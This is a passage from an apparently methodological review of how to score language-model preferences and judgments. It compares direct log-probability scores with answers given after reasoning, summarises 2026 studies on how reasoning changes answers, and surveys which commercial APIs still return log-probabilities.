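A direct score leaves out $r$, and a score taken after one reasoning text covers only one term of the sum. Suppose a model writes a favourable rationale 30% of the time and an unfavourable one the rest of the time, and the probability of YES is 0.98 after a favourable rationale and 0.02 after an unfavourable one. The model outputs YES 31% of the time, but a score taken after one rationale would be either 0.98 or 0.02. Something similar happened with the coupons, where 87% of the rationale-trained model's scores after a rationale were below 0.02 or above 0.98.

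A direct score misses more when reasoning changes the answer more often. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five commercial and open models, once with reasoning on and once with it off or at its lowest setting. Between 1% and 9% of the verdicts changed. Some of these changes may be chance, since repeated answers in the same mode disagreed on up to 7 scenarios. Some models also barely reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

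Longer reasoning on harder tasks changes more answers. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted Qwen3-4B after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer. The answer changed at some point in 32% of cases, averaged over exam questions, mathematics, search queries and tool choices. On multiple-choice questions, about half the answers never changed.

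Models sometimes appear to settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict whether a model would call a tool, using its internal activations from before the first reasoning token. Training on reasoning can weaken this tendency. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), the average probability that a medical model gave its eventual answer before reasoning fell from 0.75 to 0.64 after the researchers trained it on another model's reasoning.

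When scores taken with and without reasoning differ, the score taken after reasoning isn't always the better measure of a preference. Buchanan and Foster found that reasoning before answering made models' choices among investments more sensitive to position. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and Qwen3 8B's changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a model chose the same option in both orders 81.6% of the time with reasoning and 87.7% without. Even if the direct score is more stable, it may describe a situation that users never encounter.

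Forcing an immediate answer can also make a model look much less capable than it is. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked 29 open models for only the final answer. On two mathematics tests, the models wrote long answers 43% of the time anyway, and many of these contained reasoning. The researchers then started the answer themselves and cut it off after 16 tokens. Asking Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, to reason step by step raised its accuracy on competition mathematics by 2.7 points compared with asking for only the final answer, but by 16.0 points compared with forcing the answer. A first-token score restricts the model even more than a forced answer does, and like the first letters in opinion surveys, it may record a reply that the model would seldom give.

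### Which commercial models still show log-probabilities

Access to log-probabilities from commercial models depends on the provider and has become less reliable. Google added them to Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A later thread on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reports that requests for log-probabilities from previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro worked at first, then began to fail with an error that the models did not support them. Another user, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, got none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

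Access to log-probabilities from OpenAI's models depends on the settings. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user obtained them from gpt-5.4 with reasoning turned off but had trouble with gpt-5.4-mini. Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that the list of log-probabilities came back empty when the user required the reply to follow a fixed data format. Kraisingkorn and colleagues got none from gpt-5.5. These are users' experiences, and both companies have since released newer models, so a researcher has to test the exact model and settings before planning a study around them.

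Researchers may not be able to turn reasoning off either. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer allow it. With such models, a researcher can still sample many complete answers and count them, but the estimates will have sampling noise. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, 100 samples estimate that share with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and reducing the error to 1 point takes 2,500 samples.
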